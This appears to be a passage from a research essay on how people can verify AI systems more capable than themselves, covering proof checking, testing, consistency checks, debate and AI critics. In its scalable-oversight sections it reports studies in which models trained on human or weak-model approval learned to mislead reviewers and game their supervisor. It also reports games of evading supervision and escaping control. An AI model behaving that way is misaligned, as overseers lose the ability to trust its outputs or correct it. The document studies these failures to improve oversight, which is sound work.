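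Abstaining may also affect how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski and colleagues had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. Some participants were told that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, and it then withheld advice on two decisions chosen at random. Everyone received good advice on the last two decisions. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, 53.3% accepted this advice if the AI had sometimes abstained and 38.2% if it had always advised. Among the others, 68.1% accepted it if the AI had sometimes abstained and 73.4% if it had always advised, a difference that could be due to chance.

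Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires confident people because they have to keep weighing it against their own views. Their figures support this only weakly, since lower mental effort accounted for about 2 points of the 15-point difference. The participants were not selected as professionals, and their self-rated skill, not their actual accuracy, predicted the effect. All the advice was good, so accepting more of it could do no harm. The same technique could make overconfident experts listen to an AI that makes mistakes, but they might then accept more of its errors too.

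### Rules for whole tasks

A hospital can set rules for whole tasks instead of relying on the AI's confidence. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu propose that clinicians defer to an AI on tasks where it does better than they do and scrutinise it where it does worse. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a similar proposal by Rajpurkar and a colleague. A trauma centre might let AI review chest X-rays first overnight but have doctors go first when they are teaching residents. In another version, an AI clears the normal results and radiologists read the rest.

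Such rules are easy to explain to clinicians, who would know before they open a case how much to trust the AI. But the rules require good evidence about each task. To show that an AI with 95% accuracy beats experts with 90% accuracy, a hospital would need to test each on about 430 cases with known answers, and repeat the comparison for every new model. Narrower categories would fit the strengths of people and AI more closely, but each would contain fewer cases to test.

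A rule that covers a whole task can miss the cases where experts know more than the AI. An AI might deserve deference on chest X-rays in general and still be wrong about a patient whose old operation it has no record of. A radiologist who knows about the operation should overrule the AI, but a rule covering all chest X-rays would require her to defer.

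## Which checks do not require knowing more than the AI?

A juror who hears two engineers disagree about why a bridge collapsed knows too little to settle the matter herself, but she may still have good reasons to believe one of them. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what such reasons could be.

The novices he has in mind have no opinions on the subject, or don't trust their opinions enough to use them. An expert reviewing a better AI has opinions, and most are right. But she can't judge the AI by how often it agrees with her, as she would a trainee, because she would mark it down whenever it was right and she was wrong.

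### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice can consider: the arguments each expert offers, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to assess them, signs of interest or bias, and each expert's track record.

Arguments help only where the novice can check them. Goldman separates *esoteric* statements, which only specialists can judge, from *exoteric* ones, which outsiders can judge too. An AI's argument for a diagnosis may contain both. A physician can look up whether a patient's potassium rose overnight, even if she can't tell whether a faint pattern on the scan means what the AI claims. If it didn't rise, she has found a flaw in the argument. Confirming the rise would still leave the claim about the scan unchecked.

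Goldman thinks a novice can also learn from watching experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more. Researchers have since applied this idea to debates between AI systems. Goldman warns against being impressed by quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too. Smoothness is an even worse guide with a language model, which usually writes just as fluently when it is wrong.

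Agreement among experts can mean much less than it seems to. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more by asking them. If one source X has asserted a claim H, agreement from a second source Y adds evidence for H only if

P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is true) > P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is false).

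If Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement is no evidence that X is right, even though Y sometimes disagrees.

The table applies this to two AI models that are each right on 90% of yes/no questions, where both answers are equally likely beforehand.

| How the second model relates to the first | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Chance that a shared answer is right |
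|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90% | 10% | 98.8% |
| Many shared errors | 95% | 55% | 94.0% |
| Identical answers | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |

Models that learned from much the same text are likely to be in the middle row or below it. Goldman rejected the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion to him that people should assume experts are independent until they have evidence to the contrary, because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third party. His objection applies more strongly to language models, because developers train them on overlapping collections of text and sometimes on another model's answers. Agreement among five models may therefore be little better as evidence than one model's answer.

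A second opinion is worth more if it is reached in a different way. Goldman says the second expert might have separate evidence, such as her own experiment, or might examine the first expert's reasons and look for objections he had missed. A blood test would therefore be better confirmation of an AI's reading of a scan than another model's reading of the same scan.

Relying on qualified assessors is a problem when nobody is better qualified than the AI. Goldman points out that credentials rest on agreement with the people who award them. If experts wrote a benchmark's answer key, its scores likewise rest on agreement with those experts, including with their errors. Companies can supervise specialists who know more than their managers, and yondonfu's *Supervising unreliable experts* mentions peer review and exercises in which people deliberately look for flaws. But the reviewers are usually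 specialists of similar ability, and for an AI that outperforms everyone, the only such reviewers may be other AI systems.

Interests and biases are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The company that sells an AI earns money from it and often decides which results to publish. This is a good reason to want independent tests, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular answer is right, since the company earns money from right and wrong answers alike.

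Goldman considers track records the most promising source of evidence, because a statement that only experts can judge now may be one that anyone can check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people can conclude that she has special knowledge without having it themselves. An AI can build a much longer record than any human, often within days.

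A reviewer who knows that an AI is right 95% of the time doesn't know which 5% of its answers are wrong. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways to decide whom to believe when experts conflict, which are to assess the issue yourself or to assess how reliable the experts are. Goldman chose the second because a novice has little hope of succeeding at the first. That is reasonable for someone deciding whom to trust, but it mostly helps a reviewer decide when to accept the AI's answers. To catch particular errors, she needs a way to test the answers themselves.

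### Cognitive islands

In some fields, only experts can recognise other experts. Nguyen (2020) calls these fields *cognitive islands* in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*. A field is an island if outsiders have no test whose result they can understand, and no other field that has such a test depends on its findings.

Particle physics meets only the first condition. Most people can't judge a particle physicist's work, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor runs. Nguyen thinks morality and art probably meet both. He also describes "cognitive swamps", fields that are merely hard to check, such as high-end finance before the mortgage crash.

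People can still learn from each other in fields where it takes expertise to recognize an expert. In one of Nguyen's examples, an academic adviser keeps raising arguments that his student hadn't considered and, after some thought, finds better than her own. She can conclude that he is the better thinker even though she started out disagreeing with him. Similarly, a radiologist could discover that an AI detects more than she does if it kept pointing to small fractures that she then saw for herself. This works only for answers that she can follow once someone explains them.

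The danger is that people use the same judgement that needs correcting to choose their advisers. Nguyen calls the result a *runaway echo chamber*, which can form without laziness or bad faith. Suppose a hospital chooses between two AI systems by how often each agrees with its specialists. If the specialists share a mistaken belief, the hospital will tend to choose the system that shares it, and the system's agreement will then make the specialists more confident in that belief.

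### Checking proofs by computer

Nguyen gives number theory as an example of a field outsiders can't test, and writes that he could not tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. A computer can now tell them apart if someone writes the proof in a form it can check.

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in its own formal language. The author first writes the definitions and the statement to prove, then the proof. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or results it has already checked. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

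One example is the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author might define a number n as even if some whole number k satisfies n = k + k. Given two even numbers a = r + r and b = s + s, the author has to supply a k for a + b, and chooses r + s. The kernel then checks that a + b equals (r + s) + (r + s). This check is the same whether a professor or an AI thought of r + s, and regardless of how they found it.

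Authors can write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved in a Lean proof. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results on long-standing open problems, with a 249-page manuscript and Lean files that contained no such gaps, according to Quartz (2026). Someone also has to check that the author hasn't added a doubtful claim as an axiom, but Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described the model's attempts at ten research-level problems and noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By August, a reader who couldn't follow the arguments could at least have a computer check them.

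### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger collection of math manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

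The number in the title is 719 because OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated a central argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by OpenAI with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts.

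Lean catches errors like a wrong sign, since a formal version of the argument would have failed at that step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but he worries about the proofs that lack a Lean version, which make up more than half of the total. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

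Without Lean, checking depends on a few specialists with limited time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40 pages of abstracts overwhelming. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

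Lee also asked another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the prominent results. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This doesn't settle much. If the unreleased model is better at mathematics than GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-5.6 Sol's objection, like a human expert's, is probably wrong more often than right. A Lean proof would settle whether the argument was valid without anyone having to decide which model is right.

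Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. They matter because the number of convincing but wrong proofs depends on how many problems the model attempted. Suppose it correctly solved 350 of the 4,000 and produced a convincing wrong proof for just 1% of the rest. That would be about 37 wrong proofs, or nearly one in ten of those that looked right. Lean would reject all of them if someone stated the problems correctly in Lean.

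### Proving the wrong thing

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check that the statement says what the author meant.

The twin prime conjecture, which is still unsolved, says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Stated formally, for every number N there is a prime p larger than N such that p + 2 is also prime. If someone formalizing the conjecture leaves out "larger than N", the statement becomes trivially true, because p = 3 works for every N. Lean will then accept a very short proof that is valid but does not prove the conjecture.

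Any mathematician would notice this slip, but the statement of a research result may depend on dozens of definitions, any of which could be slightly off. For example, an author might define a kind of object so strictly that none exists. Every claim about such objects would then be true, because no object could contradict it.

Goldman's point about copied opinions applies here too. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the model that found the August results also wrote their Lean versions. Lean checks the proofs independently of the model, but if the model misunderstood a problem when solving it, it may well have made the same mistake when writing the formal statement. It would be safer for specialists to write the formal statement before any model attempts the problem.

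Someone also has to judge whether the result is new and whether it matters. Scientific American reports that a key step in one earlier result from OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which made it less novel than it first appeared. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". A proof checker could have confirmed that the step was valid, but it could not have identified where the ideas came from.

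With a formal proof, the expert still has to read the statement and its definitions closely, which may take a few pages, but she doesn't have to follow hundreds of pages of argument that may be beyond her. The extra work of formalising the proof seems manageable for the AI. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

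### Testing code

Programmers can check code more simply, by running it and seeing whether it gives the right results. For some tasks this takes far less skill than writing the code. Few people can quickly find the two prime factors of 8,051, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that they are the answer. Similarly, a short program can check that another program has sorted a list by comparing each item with the next and confirming that nothing is missing.

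Tests cover only the inputs somebody tries. Suppose an AI writes a function that calls every year divisible by four a leap year. The function passes tests on 2023, 2024, 2028 and even 2000, but it fails on 2100, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. Someone who knew that rule would test 2100 first, but someone who didn't could test every year from 1904 to 2096 without finding the mistake.

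Random tests find common errors quickly and rare ones slowly. If a program fails on one input in 1,000, it has a 90% chance of passing 100 random tests. A 95% chance of seeing a failure requires about 3,000 tests. Attackers don't choose their inputs at random, so a security flaw can do great harm even if no ordinary user would trigger it. A formal proof about the program covers every input, but it requires a formal statement of what the program should do, which few programs have.

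If the AI writes the tests as well as the code, the same misunderstanding can appear in both. An AI that thinks 2100 is a leap year may write a test that expects the wrong answer, and its code will pass. An expert therefore still has to decide what the program should do and which inputs are likely to break it. They may also have to look for problems that no test covers, since *Building to the Test* found that coding agents can pass every test and still deliver an incomplete library.

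### Looking for contradictions

When nobody knows the right answer, a reviewer can still notice that two answers can't both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turn this into a general method. They ask a model groups of questions whose answers must be consistent with each other, then check whether they are. They apply the method to systems that are hard to check in other ways, such as chess programs and models that forecast future events, and give examples of inconsistent answers in each area they studied. They note that the result of a game shows how good a chess program's decisions were overall, but that it is hard to use the result to find individual bad decisions in advance.

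Suppose an AI estimates a 70% chance that a city will close a certain bridge by the end of 2028, and a 60% chance that it will do so by the end of 2030. Every closure by 2028 is also a closure by 2030, so the second chance can't be lower than the first. Because the estimates are 10 points apart in the wrong direction, at least one is off by at least 5 points. A reviewer can work this out without knowing anything about bridges. She can't tell which estimate is wrong, though, and an AI that said 70% and 75% would pass the check even if the bridge were sound and both estimates were far too high.

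Contradictions can also show which cases need an expert. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 patients' records and gets 50 yes/no diagnoses wrong. It makes 30 of these errors however the record is worded. The other 20 come from 40 cases in which its answer depends on the wording and is as likely to be wrong as right. If a hospital resubmits each record once with the same facts in a different order, the answer will change in about 20 of those 40 cases, and the first answer will have been wrong in about 10 of them. With ten versions of each record, nearly all 40 cases will show a contradiction. Experts could then review 40 cases in which half of the answers are wrong, instead of 1,000 in which one in 20 is. This review would still miss the 30 errors that don't depend on wording.

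Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr note that averaging several of a model's answers can make it more consistent. This may also make it more accurate, but if it doesn't, a consistency check will find fewer of the model's errors. The check can also find an error too late. In the attack on KataGo, the program's confidence often collapsed only just before it lost its stones. The drop showed that its earlier estimates had been wrong, but by then the game was lost.

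For this check, the expert needs to know which answers must be consistent with each other. If two chess positions are the same except that White and Black have swapped places, the evaluation should swap too. A chest X-ray and its mirror image don't have to get the same reading, because the mirrored X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side, which is a real but rare condition. An AI that changes its reading may therefore be right.

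### Predictions and experiments

People can use Goldman's eclipse to check a single answer as well as a track record, because anyone can see whether the prediction came true. They can check a repair the same way, since even a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the car starts.

Checking answers against outcomes is most useful when the outcome arrives before the answer has done harm. A forecast of tomorrow's rain is easy to check, but a model that predicts whether patients will survive for five years can't be fully checked until five years later, when its developer will probably have replaced it. In other cases the decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. When a judge detains someone, no one can find out whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

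Researchers can sometimes get an answer sooner by running an experiment. If an AI proposes a compound that should kill a certain bacterium, a laboratory can grow the bacterium with and without the compound, even if nobody understands why it might work.

Experiments can also give wrong results. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 compounds and 100 of them work. An experiment that detects 80% of the compounds that work, and gives a false positive for 5% of those that don't, will give 125 positive results, but only 80 of those compounds will work. If the laboratory repeats the experiment on those 125, about 66 will test positive again, and about 97% of those will work. Someone still has to choose a fair comparison and decide how many repeats are enough. They also have to know whether killing a bacterium in a dish is evidence that a compound will help a patient, because an AI could be right about the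 first and wrong about the second.

### Which fields allow which checks

The table ranks fields roughly by how many of these checks they allow.

| Field | Formal proof | Tests or calculation | Consistency | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | For some programs | Yes | Yes | Often within days |
| Mathematics | Yes, once someone formalises the problem | For particular cases | Yes | Rarely |
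| Chess and Go | No | For simple endgames in chess | Yes | Within hours |
| Laboratory science | No | Sometimes, by simulation | Yes | Weeks to years |
| Medical diagnosis | No | For doses and risk scores | Yes | Sometimes, after months or years |
| Weather forecasting | No | No | Yes | Within days |
| Bail decisions | No | No | Yes | Only for people who are released |
| Ethics and art | No | No | Yes | No |

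The number of checks is only a crude guide to how safely people can use an AI they can't evaluate. Weather forecasting allows just two, but one of them gives a clear result every day, so it is much easier to supervise than medical diagnosis. In mathematics, a formal proof can provide more assurance than all the other checks combined.

Consistency is the only check available in every field, and it is also the weakest, because wrong answers can be perfectly consistent with each other. In ethics and art it may be the only check, so experts in those fields have the least protection against choosing an AI because it shares their mistakes.

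Most professions include work from several rows. A cancer specialist might ask an AI to calculate a dose, to predict whether a tumour will shrink, and to advise whether a dying patient should have more treatment. A pharmacist can check the dose within minutes, and a scan can check the prediction within months. The specialist can check the advice about further treatment by asking whether the AI would say the same about a similar patient, but no later result will show that the advice was right.

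## Can AI assistance let people supervise a system that outperforms them?

When no proof, test or outcome can show whether an AI's advice was right, another AI might still help a person judge it. It could point out a weak step, argue the opposite case, or break the question into parts the person can check. Researchers call such methods *scalable oversight*, because they want supervision to keep working when a system becomes more capable than its supervisors.

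These methods matter for more than checking individual answers, because developers also use human judgements to train AI. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the first model to give answers with higher predicted ratings. If raters can't see a certain kind of error, training won't discourage it, and may teach the model to repeat it if it makes answers look better.

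### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge the work of small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The models answered questions about long passages or wrote short programs. Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely raised the share that were correct. Reviewers' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on the programs and from 42.9% to 58.5% in one version of the reading task, which is worse than random guessing.

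Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. After training, they argued more consistently for their wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. Reviewers tried as hard as before and spent slightly longer on the programs. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

The reviewers had only three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and the models were much weaker than current ones. For the programs, the researchers used two simple tests as a stand-in for human ratings during training. The effect may therefore differ in size today, but the incentive remains wherever developers train a model on the approval of people who can't see all of its errors.

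### Experts as scorers

To test a method of assistance, researchers need people who know less than the AI and someone who can tell whether those people reached the right answer. Ajeya Cotra proposed such an experiment in 2021. Non-experts use the method to supervise the AI, and experts who know more than the AI score the result. The experiment is now called *sandwiching* because the AI's ability lies between that of the two groups. For example, if a method lets lay people get reliable medical answers from a model that knows more medicine than they do, doctors can confirm that it worked.

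In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of the simplest possible method, letting people chat with an unreliable language model. The participants did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without it. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues gathered, people with AI help did not, on average, outperform both the AI alone and people working without it.

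Sandwiching relies on experts to score the results, which they can't reliably do once an AI outperforms them. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that scalable oversight is, by definition, for tasks that people struggle to evaluate, so it is hard to verify that a method works on those tasks. Researchers therefore use questions with known answers and create a gap in ability by hiding information from the judge or using a weaker model as the judge. These experiments show whether a method works across an artificial gap, but it is a further assumption that the method would also help a radiologist supervise an AI that detects things on a scan that she can't see.

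### How a debate could help a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person decides which one wins. Each system gains only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

"AI safety via debate" gives an example from Go. A novice can't judge a move by AlphaZero, but a second copy of AlphaZero can show the best reply, the first copy can answer it, and so on to the end of the game. The novice then only has to count the score.

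In another of their examples, the debaters narrow a claim to something the judge can check. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. Bob asks for separate counts for each half of the range. There are 15 primes up to 50 and 10 above it, so Alice has to add one somewhere to reach 26. If she says the upper half contains 11, Bob points to that half and asks her to divide it again. After at most seven divisions, she has to claim that a particular number, perhaps 99, is prime when it isn't. The judge can see that 99 is 9 times 11. With a range of a million numbers, 20 divisions would be enough.

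A judge who follows this debate needs to add and to test one number, but never has to count the primes. In complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, a judge with limited time can check answers to problems in a class called NP. Irving and colleagues show that if both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most researchers believe is much larger. With one statement x from Alice and one reply y from Bob, Alice deserves to win on question q if

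∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

This means she can make a statement that the judge H will accept no matter how Bob replies. Longer debates add more turns in the same pattern.

The mathematics assumes that an honest debater can always find the winning reply. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this could take an impossible amount of computation in the original scheme. They designed debates that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount, even against an opponent with vastly more. But an honest debater may still know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing why. An opponent might present an argument with 1,000 plausible steps, one of them false. If the honest debater can't tell which one and picks a step at random for the judge to check, it will almost always be a true one.

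### Missing information and missing ability

The best-known positive result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. Two language models that had read the story each argued for a different answer. The models could quote from the story, and software marked the genuine quotations. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, which had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

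Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after talking to a single adviser and 60% with no help. When weaker language models acted as judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, because persuasive models improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. More persuasive single advisers made these judges less accurate.

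These judges lacked information, but they could recognise a decisive quotation once they saw it. People who lack the ability to recognise the evidence are harder to help. For example, a physician who can't see a faint pattern on a scan may still not see it after an AI points to it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, with weaker models as judges. When the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see, judges were more accurate with debate than when they answered alone. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where judge and debaters had the same information, debate helped a little or not at all.

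Two later studies gave AI debates to people who also had beliefs of their own. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on claims about little-known technologies, with a much more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, as both debaters. The table gives judges' accuracy before and after they received help. For the first study, the "before" figure is for people who answered without help.

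| Study | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate beat the single adviser in all three studies. It raised judges' accuracy by 28 points in the first, but by only about 7 and 16 points in the later two, where the questions weren't about a hidden story. The 2026 result is also weaker than it looks, because the debate group began below chance and its final score works out at 53 right answers from 92 people, which isn't reliably better than guessing between two options. Combining several people's judgements after a debate, with more weight given to confident ones, produced 65.3% accuracy.

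None of these trials used experts as judges. An expert would recognise more false claims than a lay judge, so a debate might help her more. But she might also be more confident in her first answer and discount both debaters' arguments, as the tutors in an earlier experiment discounted good advice.

### Comparing debate with simply accepting the answer

The single adviser in these experiments is assigned the wrong answer half the time, which makes it easy for debate to do better. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge with a single adviser, but an ordinary AI isn't assigned wrong answers half the time.

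In the counts published by Rahman and colleagues, judges ended up right 84% of the time when the single adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they had responded the same way to an adviser that was right 95% of the time, they would have been right about 82% of the time. That is better than the 70% they achieved after a debate, but worse than the 95% they would have achieved by accepting all of the adviser's answers.

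When the adviser contradicted a judge's first answer, the judge switched 75% of the time if the adviser was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.65, a little higher than the 0.4 from the ten datasets described earlier.

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues included a version of debate that is closer to ordinary review, in which the first AI chooses its own answer and the second attacks it. When a single AI chose its own answer and advised the judges without an opponent, they were equally convinced whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges a bit less accurate when the first AI was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. As with expert overrides, adding an opponent helps overall only if the AI is wrong often enough, or if its errors do enough harm.

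### Written criticism

An AI critic can describe an answer's apparent flaws without arguing for a different answer. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that such criticisms helped people find flaws in summaries. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues reported similar results for code with CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find bugs. Both critics sometimes described problems that didn't exist.

The problems a critic invents matter more as the AI's errors become rarer. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 50 wrong. A critic objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, which gives 40 sound objections and 95 invented ones. A reviewer who accepts every objection will fix 40 answers and spoil 95. If she instead judges each objection and is right 90% of the time, she will fix 36 and spoil about 10, while reviewing only 135 answers instead of 1,000.

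More recent work supports this emphasis on checking. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger language models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. A critic could agree or disagree with each proposed solution. In three of the five pairings, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, mostly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong ones. The critic didn't help in the other two pairings.

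The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked much less once they could read a critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. They also found that a single criticism gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added work without improving accuracy. Before giving reviewers an AI critic, a hospital could use cases with known answers to test whether the critic is better than the reviewers at spotting errors and whether the reviewers check its claims.

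### Dividing the work

In the prime-number example, Bob's objections determine which part of the claim the judge examines. People can also divide a task in advance and check every part. A nurse may be unable to judge a whole treatment plan but can check the conversion of the patient's weight.

Developers use a similar method in training, with *process reward models* that score each step of an answer instead of only its conclusion. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics and code, where steps often have verifiable answers. Open-ended work often has no such answers. In *recursive reward modelling*, people train AI systems to evaluate simpler work, then use those systems to help evaluate harder work.

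Checking every step creates many chances for false alarms. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps will find fault with about a third of correct answers that have 20 steps. Dividing a task into parts can also leave out the part that matters. The model Xu and colleagues tested, for example, wrote ten questions about a gardening conversation and none about the malicious link in it.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

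Burns and colleagues tested in 2023 whether a strong model could learn from a weaker one and outperform it. In *weak-to-strong* training, the weaker model labels the examples and the stronger model learns from those labels, including the mistakes. Researchers then compare the stronger model with the weaker one and with a copy of the stronger model trained on correct labels. The weaker model stands in for people training an AI more capable than they are.

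A student can surpass its teacher if the teacher's mistakes have no pattern. If 10% of the labels on a set of X-rays are wrong because the labeller's attention slipped at random, the student can't predict the errors, so the best rule it can learn from the labels is still the right one. But if the labeller always overlooks one kind of faint fracture, the student can learn to overlook it too. Experts' shared blind spots cause this second kind of error, so weak-to-strong training is least dependable where an AI could teach experts the most.

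In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using only a weaker model's verdicts. The trained model surpassed its supervisor, solving 72.6% of the test problems compared with the weaker model's 66.7%. With further training, however, its accuracy fell while its ratings kept rising, because it had learned to produce wrong solutions that the weaker model accepted. Wen and colleagues found the same problem with human reviewers.

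The researchers then trained the model to debate, both solving problems and criticising solutions, with the same weak judge deciding between the two sides. Accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain in peak accuracy was small, but the stability is valuable because developers who lack correct answers can't tell when to stop training. This is probably the best evidence that AI assistance can protect training from a supervisor's blind spots, although the supervisor was a language model and the subject was mathematics.

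### How far ahead can the AI be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful supervision changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to evade supervision and the other tries to prevent the evasion. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points.

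They then estimated how well supervision would work in stages. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. For a system 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability, they estimated these chances that every stage would succeed:

| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden culprit in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
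| Finding a deliberate flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The chances fall further for stronger systems. Adding stages makes each one easier, but every stage has to succeed. Suppose a game favours supervisors enough that directly supervising a system 400 points stronger works 50% of the time. With one model halfway between them in strength, each of the two stages works 76% of the time, and both work 58% of the time. With four stages, the chance falls to 52%. If the game gives supervisors no built-in advantage, supervising the same system works 9% of the time with one stage and 6% with two.

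These games are crude versions of real supervision. The flaws in the code were often obvious to people, and models acting out an escape may behave differently from models attempting one. A judge can also win half of two-sided debates by guessing, so the table doesn't show that debate is five times as safe as inspecting code. But the study gives reason to doubt that people could supervise a far stronger system simply by putting enough intermediate models between it and themselves.

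### When the helper is wrong too

The main objection to all these methods is that the helper is also an AI. It may make the same mistake as the system it is checking, or it may persuade the reviewer without informing her. The reviewer then faces Goldman's problem again, with two experts to assess instead of one.

KataGo illustrates the first danger. If two copies of it had debated a position with a ring of stones, neither would have been likely to mention the threat to the ring, because KataGo didn't recognise it. Researchers found the flaw by training a different program to beat KataGo. Separately developed models might likewise be useful as critics, as long as they don't share the same blind spots.

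Carro and colleagues found some support for using a varied group of judges. In their study, language models acted as judges and discussed a debate in groups of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In groups with different models and personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

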